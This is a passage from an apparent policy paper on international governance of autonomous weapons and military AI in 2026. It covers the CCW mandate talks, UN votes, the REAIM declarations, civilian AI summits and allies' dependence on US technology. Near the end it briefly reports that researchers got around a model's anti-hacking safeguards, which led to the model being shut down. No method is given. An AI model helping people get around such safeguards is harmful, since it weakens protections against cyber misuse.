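The paper's best-known case is the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is good evidence that guidance can reduce the number of bombs an army needs. But people chose the target, and an aircrew aimed the laser that guided the bombs, so the case does not show that weapons that choose their own targets make fewer mistakes.

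Another example is the CBU-105, which releases submunitions designed to find tanks and other armoured vehicles. American officials presented it as safer than scattering unguided explosives, although Human Rights Watch had already reported that its submunitions had malfunctioned in Yemen and injured civilians. A design that works well in tests may do worse in war.

The 2018 paper states that smart weapons "have been shown to reduce risks of harm", but it gives no casualty figures and relies on manufacturers' web pages for several of its examples. The November 2026 paper also asserts that states' existing practice "demonstrates" that autonomy can reduce risks to civilians. To test these claims properly, researchers would need to compare the harm from similar attacks with and without autonomous target selection, but armed forces rarely publish such data.

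Greater accuracy may also lead an army to attack more often. Suppose autonomy cuts wrongful strikes from 10 per 100 to 5. If the army then strikes 300 times instead of 100, wrongful strikes rise from 10 to 15. Campaigners' reports of civilian harm from military AI in Iran and Gaza have a similar gap, because they do not show what the same forces would have done without AI. Neither side has shown whether autonomy saves lives overall.

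Even if autonomy saves lives, the right restrictions could preserve most of the benefit. The 2018 paper cites three treaties that recognise the value of self-disabling mines, torpedoes or submunitions, and the United States belongs to two of those treaties. Binding rules can therefore encourage safer designs. But a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets could remove the guns that stop incoming mortar shells.

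### Whether voluntary rules adapt faster

In its 2024 submission to the UN, the United States warned that definitions based on levels of autonomy or technical criteria could become obsolete as technology changes. A voluntary text is easier to revise than a treaty, because governments do not have to ratify each change.

Voluntary agreements can be reached quickly. Six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's first essay. A treaty could not have been ready in that time, and a national law probably could not have been either. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies rather than regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super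 intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

But companies can abandon voluntary promises as quickly as they make them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company has the strongest reason to drop its promises when keeping them would slow it down against a rival.

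Voluntary rules are not always quicker to negotiate than binding ones. In Geneva the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text. States negotiated the binding Convention on Cluster Munitions in about 15 months, from February 2007 to May 2008, but without the United States, Russia or China. Speed seems to depend at least as much on who has to agree as on whether the result is binding.

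A treaty can also avoid obsolete definitions. The United States defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, not by how its software works, and recommended the definition for that reason. Negotiators could use a similar definition in a binding text and leave technical details to annexes that are easier to change. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which the United States has joined, works partly in this way. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement.

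## How US allies acted in the 2026 autonomous weapons talks

In 2026 the parties to the CCW had to decide whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. American allies had to accept or reject particular wording and could no longer just endorse human control in general terms. Most were probably willing to vote for talks that Washington opposed, but only a few pressed for a binding treaty.

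### The September text

At the start of September, most countries in the CCW's expert group supported the draft text. The United States and Russia then proposed late changes and deletions, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, and Turkey, a NATO member, supported this, as did Russia and India.

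Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States had also formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus. The article did not name the countries, so it is unclear whether they were US allies.

The talks were due to end on Friday 4 September but ran into Saturday, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text set out elements of a possible instrument but left open whether that instrument would be binding, so an ally could accept it without taking sides on a treaty.

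### October: two timetables and a vote

Supporters of a treaty wanted the decision in November. Later in September, ministers and UN officials met at a New York forum sponsored by six governments, the ICRC, the UN human rights office and others. They called for treaty negotiations to begin at the review conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

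Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. According to Løvold, their plan was for negotiators to meet in Geneva for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol before the end of the year. The seven countries wanted the negotiators to build on the elements agreed in September, but did not list specific bans.

On 22 October, 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a negotiating mandate. The next day the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant conference committee, proposed 15 days of negotiation in 2027 and 15 in 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Schialer's draft set a slower timetable than the seven-state plan but had the same goal, a protocol binding the states that joined it.

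On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, adopted a resolution urging the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Løvold did not name the countries that abstained, so it is uncertain how individual allies other than Israel voted. With so few abstentions, most allies probably voted in favour.

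American opposition seems to have had little effect on the result. In 2023, when the United States voted in favour, the committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to a United Nations record. The United States later changed sides, but support in 2026 was only one vote lower, even though the new resolution went beyond the 2023 request for countries' views and a report and called for negotiations.

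These totals measure opinion only roughly, partly because attendance varies. The committee voted 156 to 5 in November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly voted 164 to 6 less than a month later, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). A one-vote difference between 2023 and 2026 is therefore negligible.

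Allies behaved similarly over separate resolutions on military AI. The United States voted for the first in 2024 but against its successor in 2025, when only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said it feared "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

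Israel was the only close ally to join the United States in voting against either resolution. But the other allies risked little by voting in favour. The resolutions are not binding, and an "instrument" can be voluntary, so even a government that opposed a treaty could support talks about an instrument.

### November: how the text became weaker

At two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, before the review conference opened, Russia refused to accept the agenda unless observer organisations spoke only at the end of the day. It also wanted assurances that observers would have to stop speaking if any state accused them of being political. Russia was mainly objecting to the European Union, an observer that often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Britain, Germany, Ireland and the United States criticised the conditions, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid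 to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Both meetings ended without an agenda, and on 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference as well.

Once delegates reached the main subject, a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. The wording then changed repeatedly, mostly in closed meetings. The table is based on Løvold's account from Geneva.

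| Time | What states would do | What they would produce | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 | Rules on autonomous weapons |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Mainly a clarification of existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
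| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | Existing law in more specific form, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | Not settled |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | "Prohibitions and restrictions", among other things |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" | An instrument | No mention of prohibitions or restrictions |
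| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | No clear content |

The most important deletion was the word "protocol". A CCW protocol is a treaty, but an instrument could also be a declaration or a set of guidelines. One version on Friday night would have kept "the presumption of a protocol", making a binding text the default unless states decided otherwise. The next version dropped it.

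The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than one would think from the argument over it. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. That committee, however, had been told to write a convention. The Geneva mandate specifies no legal form, so a government can spend the next two years arguing about which form the text should take.

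Without the words "prohibitions and restrictions", states could also fulfil the mandate with a list of good practices. Because they decide by consensus, any party can still reject the result.

The outcome was nevertheless a small advance on the expert group's previous mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". States now have to work on the instrument itself, with 2028 as the target. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", ABC News reported, but acknowledged that the secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. Even modest progress is unusual for the CCW's parties, which last adopted a new protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war.

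### What Russia and the United States did

Russia and the United States both opposed a binding mandate. Diplomats told the Guardian, however, that Russia was deliberately filibustering while American delegates were looking for a path to consensus, according to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The newspaper itself described Russia's stalling tactics as "uniquely obstructive". Reuters reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor on the last day with objections and minor amendments (The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026)). The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

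Løvold, by contrast, blamed both countries. The order of the changes helps to reconcile the accounts. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" on Friday night to try to win over both Russia and the United States. After 2:00 the remaining objections reportedly came from Russia, so Russia probably deserves most of the blame for the loss of "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

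By then the United States had achieved its main aim, a mandate without a commitment to binding rules, so it could be flexible. But it did make concessions. Its paper of 4 November had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text, and it agreed to two years, with the text's legal status left open. An ally that wanted some agreement could reasonably see the United States as a difficult partner and Russia as an obstacle.

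This division of blame is uncertain because the meetings were closed. Other governments may have asked for some of the square brackets in Thursday's draft.

### Where the allies stood

The allies' positions ranged from sponsoring a treaty to voting against negotiations. Some of the evidence below comes from governments' own actions and statements, and some comes only from Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's list of countries that resisted being bound.

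| Country | Position in 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, New Zealand, Ireland | A binding protocol, drafted within a year | Sponsored the seven-state proposal |
| Norway | A strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations | Statement to the General Assembly's First Committee |
| France, Germany | Negotiations, but with reluctance to be bound | The October call; the Guardian's list |
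| Britain, Japan, South Korea | A non-binding agreement | The Guardian's list; earlier statements and proposals |
| Turkey | Guidelines under existing law | Le Poidevin; the Guardian's list |
| Israel | No binding rules | Vote of 29 October; earlier statements |

Belgium is the most informative case among the sponsors because it belongs to NATO, hosts its headquarters and flies American F-35 fighters. Ireland and Austria are neutral, and the United States suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand in the 1980s in a dispute over nuclear-armed ships. Belgium sponsored the plan that Washington liked least, and Løvold reports that Belgium warned the First Committee that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Its example shows that an ally can lead a campaign for a treaty against American wishes, but Washington has had little time to respond, so it is too early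 to tell whether doing so has consequences.

Norway borders Russia and relies on NATO, but it asked for a "strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations".

Britain, Japan and South Korea co-sponsored the 2023 American draft articles, and their resistance in November was consistent with that. None of them voted against the October resolution, so they were evidently prepared to let talks go ahead, or at least unwilling to oppose them openly.

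Because Russia blocked the talks, other governments also didn't have to show how firm their opposition was. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that only about a dozen countries opposed a binding instrument. Some of these might drop their opposition if they were the last to object.

### France and Germany

France and Germany are difficult to classify. They joined the September 2025 declaration that draft rules were ready to negotiate and the October 2026 call for a mandate. Yet the Guardian listed both among the countries that resisted a binding new law and wanted a non-binding agreement instead. The list is harder to interpret because, according to Bot Mutiny, the same report said that European and NATO states had expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol.

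In 2017 France and Germany suggested a non-binding political declaration as a first step. In 2022 they and five other European countries proposed a version of the two-tier approach that would outlaw lethal weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The category they wanted to outlaw is narrow, so most systems that French and German companies might build would fall into the regulated tier. The effect on those systems would depend largely on whether the rules are binding.

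The most likely explanation is that both governments wanted formal negotiations and a ban on the most extreme weapons, but had not committed to binding rules for the rest. They could call for a mandate while holding that position, because a mandate would start talks without guaranteeing their outcome. The Friday night proposal for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts would have suited that position well.

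Another possibility is that France and Germany preferred a treaty but argued for a weaker text in Geneva to keep the United States and Russia in the talks. An observer could mistake this compromise for resistance. Their reactions on Thursday, when "instrument" first appeared as an alternative to "protocol", would show which explanation is right. Until those reactions are public, it would be wrong to count either country as a firm supporter of a treaty or as an opponent of new rules.

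### Why some allies were cautious

One possible reason is that cautious governments want to protect their own weapons. Israel makes the Harpy, and Turkey makes the Kargu-2, a small attack drone. UN experts reported in 2021 that weapons of this type in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. A South Korean company developed a sentry gun that can detect and track people, for use on the border with North Korea. The Straits Times reported that Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute accused the states blocking progress of serving "tech bosses and arms profiteers", but she offered no proof of motive in that report. Armed forces can also want such weapons for defence, regardless of profit.

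Japan fits this explanation less well. Its government says it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it may still want drones with considerable autonomy. Comparing each government's objections with what its forces plan to buy would provide better evidence. If a country accepted rules on testing but opposed limits on how long its own munitions could search for targets, its weapons programme would be the likely reason.

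The war in Ukraine has made some European governments warier of binding limits on weapons. Since 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia. Governments with the same fear might well avoid a new treaty that Russia would not join.

But the war cannot explain the whole pattern. Norway wanted a strong mandate, and the Guardian counted Ukraine itself among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. France and Germany endorsed negotiations more than three years after the full-scale invasion. British opposition also predates the invasion, as the Foreign Office said in 2015 that it saw no need for a ban because humanitarian law already provided sufficient regulation.

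That statement suggests that Britain's position rests at least partly on legal conviction. A government that sincerely thinks existing law is enough could still accept a protocol that put the same law in more specific terms, as Friday's "framework protocol" would mostly have done. It might also refuse, because it thought the protocol unnecessary or feared that courts would read new duties into the words. But if a government accepted a duty in voluntary guidelines and rejected the identical duty in a treaty, its objection would be to being bound, whatever it said about the content of the law. The next two years of talks should provide chances to see whether any government does this.

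In an October 2026 poll, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons, and support was similarly strong in France and Germany, Løvold reported. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a treaty, published the poll with the survey company Dynata, and a general question about controlling dangerous weapons is easy to agree with. Even so, these governments had little reason to fear that voters would punish them for supporting a treaty, so public opinion does not obviously explain their caution.

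Whether allies face a forced choice depends mostly on whether American pressure explains their positions, and the evidence that it does is weak. Washington asked at least six countries for support, but governments often make such requests, and Le Poidevin reported no threat or offer attached to them. The timing also counts against pressure as the main cause. Britain, South Korea and Israel resisted new law years before the American position hardened in 2026. Turkey abstained in the 2023 committee vote, when the United States voted in favour, so it was more cautious than Washington at that point.

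Israel's record is more ambiguous. It abstained in 2023 and voted against the resolution in 2026, moving in the same direction as the United States. American influence could explain the change, but the 2026 resolution also demanded more than the 2023 one, and Israel had its own reasons to dislike negotiations.

Allies can also feel pressure without being threatened. An ally that depends on American weapons may avoid a dispute before Washington asks it to, and would then have no reason to change its position when the United States hardened its own. Votes cannot show whether this happened, but internal advice to ministers could, if officials had warned that supporting a treaty might reduce their country's access to American weapons or technology. The American messages to the six governments would also help, particularly if any of those governments changed its position after receiving them.

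## What voluntary coalitions commit their members to

By the time the Geneva talks ended, most American allies had accepted several sets of commitments on AI, nearly all of them voluntary. A safety-focused coalition is a group of states that has accepted shared commitments on AI risk. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and Israel, signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. That group falls outside this definition because its declaration is mainly about protecting technology.

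Safety-focused coalitions take three forms: the signatories of a declaration, networks of government testing bodies that share methods for measuring what AI systems can do, and the parties to a treaty.

### A treaty that does not yet bind anyone

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has written a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first binding international treaty of its kind and reports that Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. The United States, Britain and Israel signed in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

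Signatories must also ratify the convention before it binds them. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the convention takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and the EU is not a member of the Council.

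Even if it were in force, the convention would have little effect on the systems in dispute here. It excludes national defence and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway declared that they would apply the main obligations to companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The EU plans to meet its obligations through its existing AI Act, so companies there may notice little change.

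### The three REAIM declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, and each of the three produced a declaration.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

The figure for The Hague comes from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by RSIS, a Singapore institute. The figure for Seoul comes from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that 85 countries attended the A Coruña summit. RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration*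 (2026) now lists 45. Seoul had its 61 endorsers by the end of its summit, so late signatures do not explain the fall in support.

The declarations became more practical as support fell. In the REAIM Call to Action (2023), governments mostly acknowledged problems, such as the risk that an army that adopts AI too late may be at a disadvantage and one that adopts it too early may cause accidental harm. The REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) set out principles, including that people can never transfer responsibility to machines and that military staff should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces. It also stressed that work on responsible AI does "not hamper" research and innovation, which addresses a common American worry.

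The Pathways to Action of REAIM (2026) contains 20 principles by Waldersee's count. Many describe things a defence ministry could actually do:

- test each system and tie it to the uses for which it has passed;
- assess legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment;
- keep audit trails, with a way to report incidents;
- carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons;
- train operators, set clear chains of command and appoint a national official for responsible AI;
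- share national policies and review methods where security allows, and consider crisis-communication arrangements with other states.

Unlike the Geneva drafts, the 2026 declaration covers decision-support systems. Endorsers agreed that such software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", taking account of factors such as training and fatigue. The operator in the earlier example, who had 3.6 seconds for each target, could hardly meet that standard. The declaration also mentions loss of control and warns that rapid advances, possibly including superintelligence, may outpace methods for checking military AI.

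The 2026 text does not mention nuclear weapons, whereas endorsers of the 2024 text called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over actions that inform and carry out decisions to use them. RSIS found the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. But the United States had endorsed the 2024 text, so at least one nuclear power could accept the principle in a voluntary declaration. The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert group, had since gone much further by recommending a legally binding agreement on human control.

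### Who endorsed the 2026 declaration

The Spanish list includes 24 of the 31 NATO members other than the United States, among them Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Turkey. It also includes the US treaty allies Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. Israel, Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states are not on the list.

Several delegates at the summit told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of those ties, had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentioned European concern in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland. The delegates' remarks are the most direct evidence so far that the alliance influenced what governments signed, but Waldersee did not name the countries. Those countries may have feared annoying Washington, or they may have been reluctant to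 make any new joint commitment while the alliance was in doubt.

The tension can account for only part of the low number of endorsements. At least 40 of the countries at the summit were not among the 45 endorsers, and at most eight of these non-endorsers belong to NATO. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, pointed to the fear of one-sided restraint, which he called a "prisoner's dilemma". RSIS added that the summit, originally planned for 2025, lost some momentum because of the delay.

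China also stayed out, although the head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, said in A Coruña that weapons must always remain under human control. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, wrote that China found terms such as "responsible use" vague and feared that the framework would preserve the Western lead. Jin thought the United States feared that rules would slow its forces and erode their advantage. A Chinese state newspaper is not a reliable source on American motives, but Washington has made a similar argument about innovation in the CCW.

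A government's absence from the list does not show that it opposes guardrails. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are not on it, but they sponsored the year's most ambitious treaty proposal. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey endorsed the declaration but were reluctant to accept binding rules in Geneva.

### From AI safety to AI impact

The civilian summits began with a narrower subject, the dangers of frontier AI, and gradually moved away from it.

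| Summit | Signatories | What governments agreed | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To identify shared risks from frontier AI, including possible catastrophic harm, and to develop policies to match | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | To cooperate on safety research and link their testing institutes | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | To make AI inclusive, ethical and sustainable, and to widen access | Refused |
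| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first | To spread AI's benefits, with security and trust among seven themes | Signed |

The summits' names also changed, from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" to France's "AI Action Summit" and India's "AI Impact Summit". In Paris the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading the technology's benefits. The meeting's other themes included economic growth, science, skills and access to computing resources, according to MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology.

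Some of this change was reasonable. The Bletchley agenda mattered most to the few countries that build or test frontier models, and a government with no such developers may well care more about access to AI. But the later declarations widened the agenda without adding safety duties to compensate. The New Delhi text contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported, though it listed voluntary projects such as pooling research. Leading AI companies also accepted two voluntary commitments there, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

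The United States stayed out of the REAIM declaration but signed the New Delhi one in the same month, partly because the two differed in content. In A Coruña, governments discussed how armed forces should test, record and supervise their AI. The New Delhi declaration contained nothing so specific, and it emphasised respect for national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Washington's signature is therefore weak evidence that it would accept more specific voluntary guardrails. Russia, China and Iran also signed the New Delhi declaration.

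### The network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are government testing bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, and traces the idea for the network to a statement that governments made in Seoul six months before the launch.

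In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a sharper focus on the science of testing, and linked public trust to wider adoption of AI. The American and British institutes had removed the word from their own names earlier that year.

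The technical work is still useful. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task at each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually report a failure, while a tester who allows ten has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Both tested the model correctly, but a minister who compares their reports could conclude that one country's version is much more dangerous. Evaluators need to agree on how many attempts to allow, which tools the model may use and how to score its answers.

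The network, which now abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, addresses problems of this kind in its first guidance (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance explains to independent evaluators how to choose a test and how to bring out a model's full abilities. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026), it also covers record-keeping and finding faults in the tests themselves. The institute's own misconfigured test in July shows why evaluators need to look for such faults.

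Members have not settled some practical questions and may disagree on them. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they test, but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to start by identifying the decision a test should inform. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

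None of this guidance obliges a member government to test a model before its release, publish the results or stop a dangerous product, even one that has failed a test.

The United States was still a member of the network in July 2026. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American testing centre, had hosted the December meeting, and the network's guidance draws on American standards. NIST stated its reasons openly in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), where it promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" and to counter authoritarian influence. The section on American leadership describes much the same aim in discussing the power to set standards, and here that aim supports a guardrail.

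It is less clear how much the American centre can now contribute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the centre, which has changed its name again, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A network for comparing tests loses much of its value if the United States, which has most of the leading developers, does not share its results, even if American staff still attend the meetings.

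### What a signatory would have to change

The 2026 REAIM declaration is the best test of voluntary commitments because it is the most specific. Its endorsers "invite all stakeholders", including themselves, to carry out its measures, but they do not promise to do so. Many of the measures begin with verbs such as "consider", "promote" and "encourage".

| Measure | What a government might have to change | Whether outsiders could tell |
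|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews of weapons | Often nothing, because many endorsers already have a treaty duty to review new weapons | Rarely, since most reviews are secret |
| Testing for defined uses | Stop using a system for tasks outside its tests | Partly, from published procurement rules |
| Audit trails | Buy software that keeps records, and store them | Only if investigators get access |
| A national official for responsible AI | Appoint someone | Yes |
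| Crisis communication | Nothing beyond considering it | Yes, if states announce a hotline |

Testing for defined uses could make the most difference. If an army has tested a drone's software only on trucks in open desert, a commander who wants to use it in a city would have to wait for new tests, which would probably protect civilians. But a government can "promote" testing in a policy paper and still let the commander go ahead, without clearly contradicting anything it endorsed.

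There is good evidence that voluntary declarations have led governments to set up institutions. The testing network grew out of the Seoul statement. The Netherlands and South Korea took ideas from the REAIM summits to the UN General Assembly, where they sponsored resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 resolution called for three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and several that had no framework then published one. Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs before the summit, so the promise was not the only reason companies adopted frameworks, but it probably helped make the practice normal. California's SB 53 later made such frameworks compulsory.

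It is much harder to tell whether any army has changed its practices, because none of the three REAIM declarations obliges governments to report on what they have done. Even if endorsers had a better record, the declarations might not be the cause, since governments that already test carefully have the least to lose by signing. A researcher could compare similar countries over time, such as Finland, which endorsed the 2026 declaration, and Estonia, which is not listed as an endorser. If Finnish forces introduced audit trails soon after February 2026 and Estonian forces did not, the declaration might have had some effect, although one pair of countries would be weak evidence.

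Such commitments can be weak. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM declarations but not the third, and it also reversed its vote on military AI at the UN. A new administration could abandon the earlier position without breaking any legal duty. It could also have left a treaty, but usually only after giving notice.

### Whether declarations build rules or replace them

Supporters see declarations as a way to build norms, or shared expectations about how states should behave. Governments that are not ready for a treaty can agree on vocabulary first and on practical steps later. The REAIM texts developed this way, from general concern in 2023 to audit trails and defined uses in 2026. An officer who wants better records from a software supplier can also point to a text the government has endorsed.

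Voluntary rules have sometimes become law. In the late 1980s governments adopted a voluntary procedure under which exporters of certain dangerous chemicals would first obtain the importing country's consent. In 1998 they turned it into a binding treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. By then officials had used the procedure for years and knew what burdens it imposed, an advantage that negotiators on autonomous weapons lack.

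Critics fear that a declaration lets governments look responsible without accepting limits, and the origin of the REAIM summits gives them a good example. Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) reports that the first summit was held because the Dutch parliament had asked its government in 2021 to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The summit's declaration is not binding and never mentions autonomous weapons. The United States presented its own voluntary Political Declaration at the same summit while it opposed treaty talks.

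RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) took a position between the two. It described the 2024 text as an improvement on the first, but argued that the text would not advance military AI governance unless countries committed resources to it.

The allies' behaviour does not support the strongest version of the critics' argument. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed the 2026 declaration and then sponsored a binding protocol, so a voluntary commitment evidently did not satisfy them. Britain has endorsed the declaration and resisted a treaty, but its resistance began long before the first REAIM summit. The declaration therefore did not create Britain's position, though it may have made it more comfortable to hold.

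The critics have a stronger case about content. In New Delhi, 86 countries endorsed a declaration without concrete commitments, while only 35 endorsed a more practical one in A Coruña. Organisers who measure success by the number of signatures will be tempted to remove anything that would require governments to change their conduct, particularly if they also want an American signature.

RSIS suggested that any future REAIM summit should work on putting guardrails into practice instead of writing a fourth declaration. Nobody had agreed to host another summit when RSIS was writing, but endorsers could begin without one. Each could publish a short annual report, leaving out military secrets, on which systems it had tested and for what uses, which incidents it had investigated, and what it had changed afterwards. If a government refused even this, critics would have much better evidence that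 it had signed for appearances.

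## How dependence on American technology limits allies

Washington gains leverage from an ally's dependence only if the ally cannot soon replace what it would lose. Suppose an AI rule is worth €500 million to an ally, and losing an American technology would cost it €50 million a month. If the ally can find a substitute in six months, it loses €300 million and can afford to keep the rule. If finding one takes two years, it loses €1.2 billion and has good reason to give up the rule before Washington withholds anything.

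Allies depend on the United States through four main channels. The replacement times here are rough estimates.

| Channel | What Washington could withhold | When an ally would feel it | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Access to models on American companies' servers | The same day | Days for most uses, years for the best cyber models |
| Chips and cloud computing | New chips, hosting and software | At the next chip order, or the same day for cloud services | Months to change cloud provider, many years to make rival chips |
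| Defence and intelligence | Satellite intelligence, spare parts, protection | Hours for intelligence, months for parts | A decade or more |
| Trade | Low tariffs on exports to the United States | When the tariff starts | Years |

Washington has used or threatened restrictions in all four channels, but usually for reasons unrelated to an ally's AI rules.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, meant for the public, had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it through a programme called Project Glasswing only to selected organisations that defend software and networks.

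According to Rasser, researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary. On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign person. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

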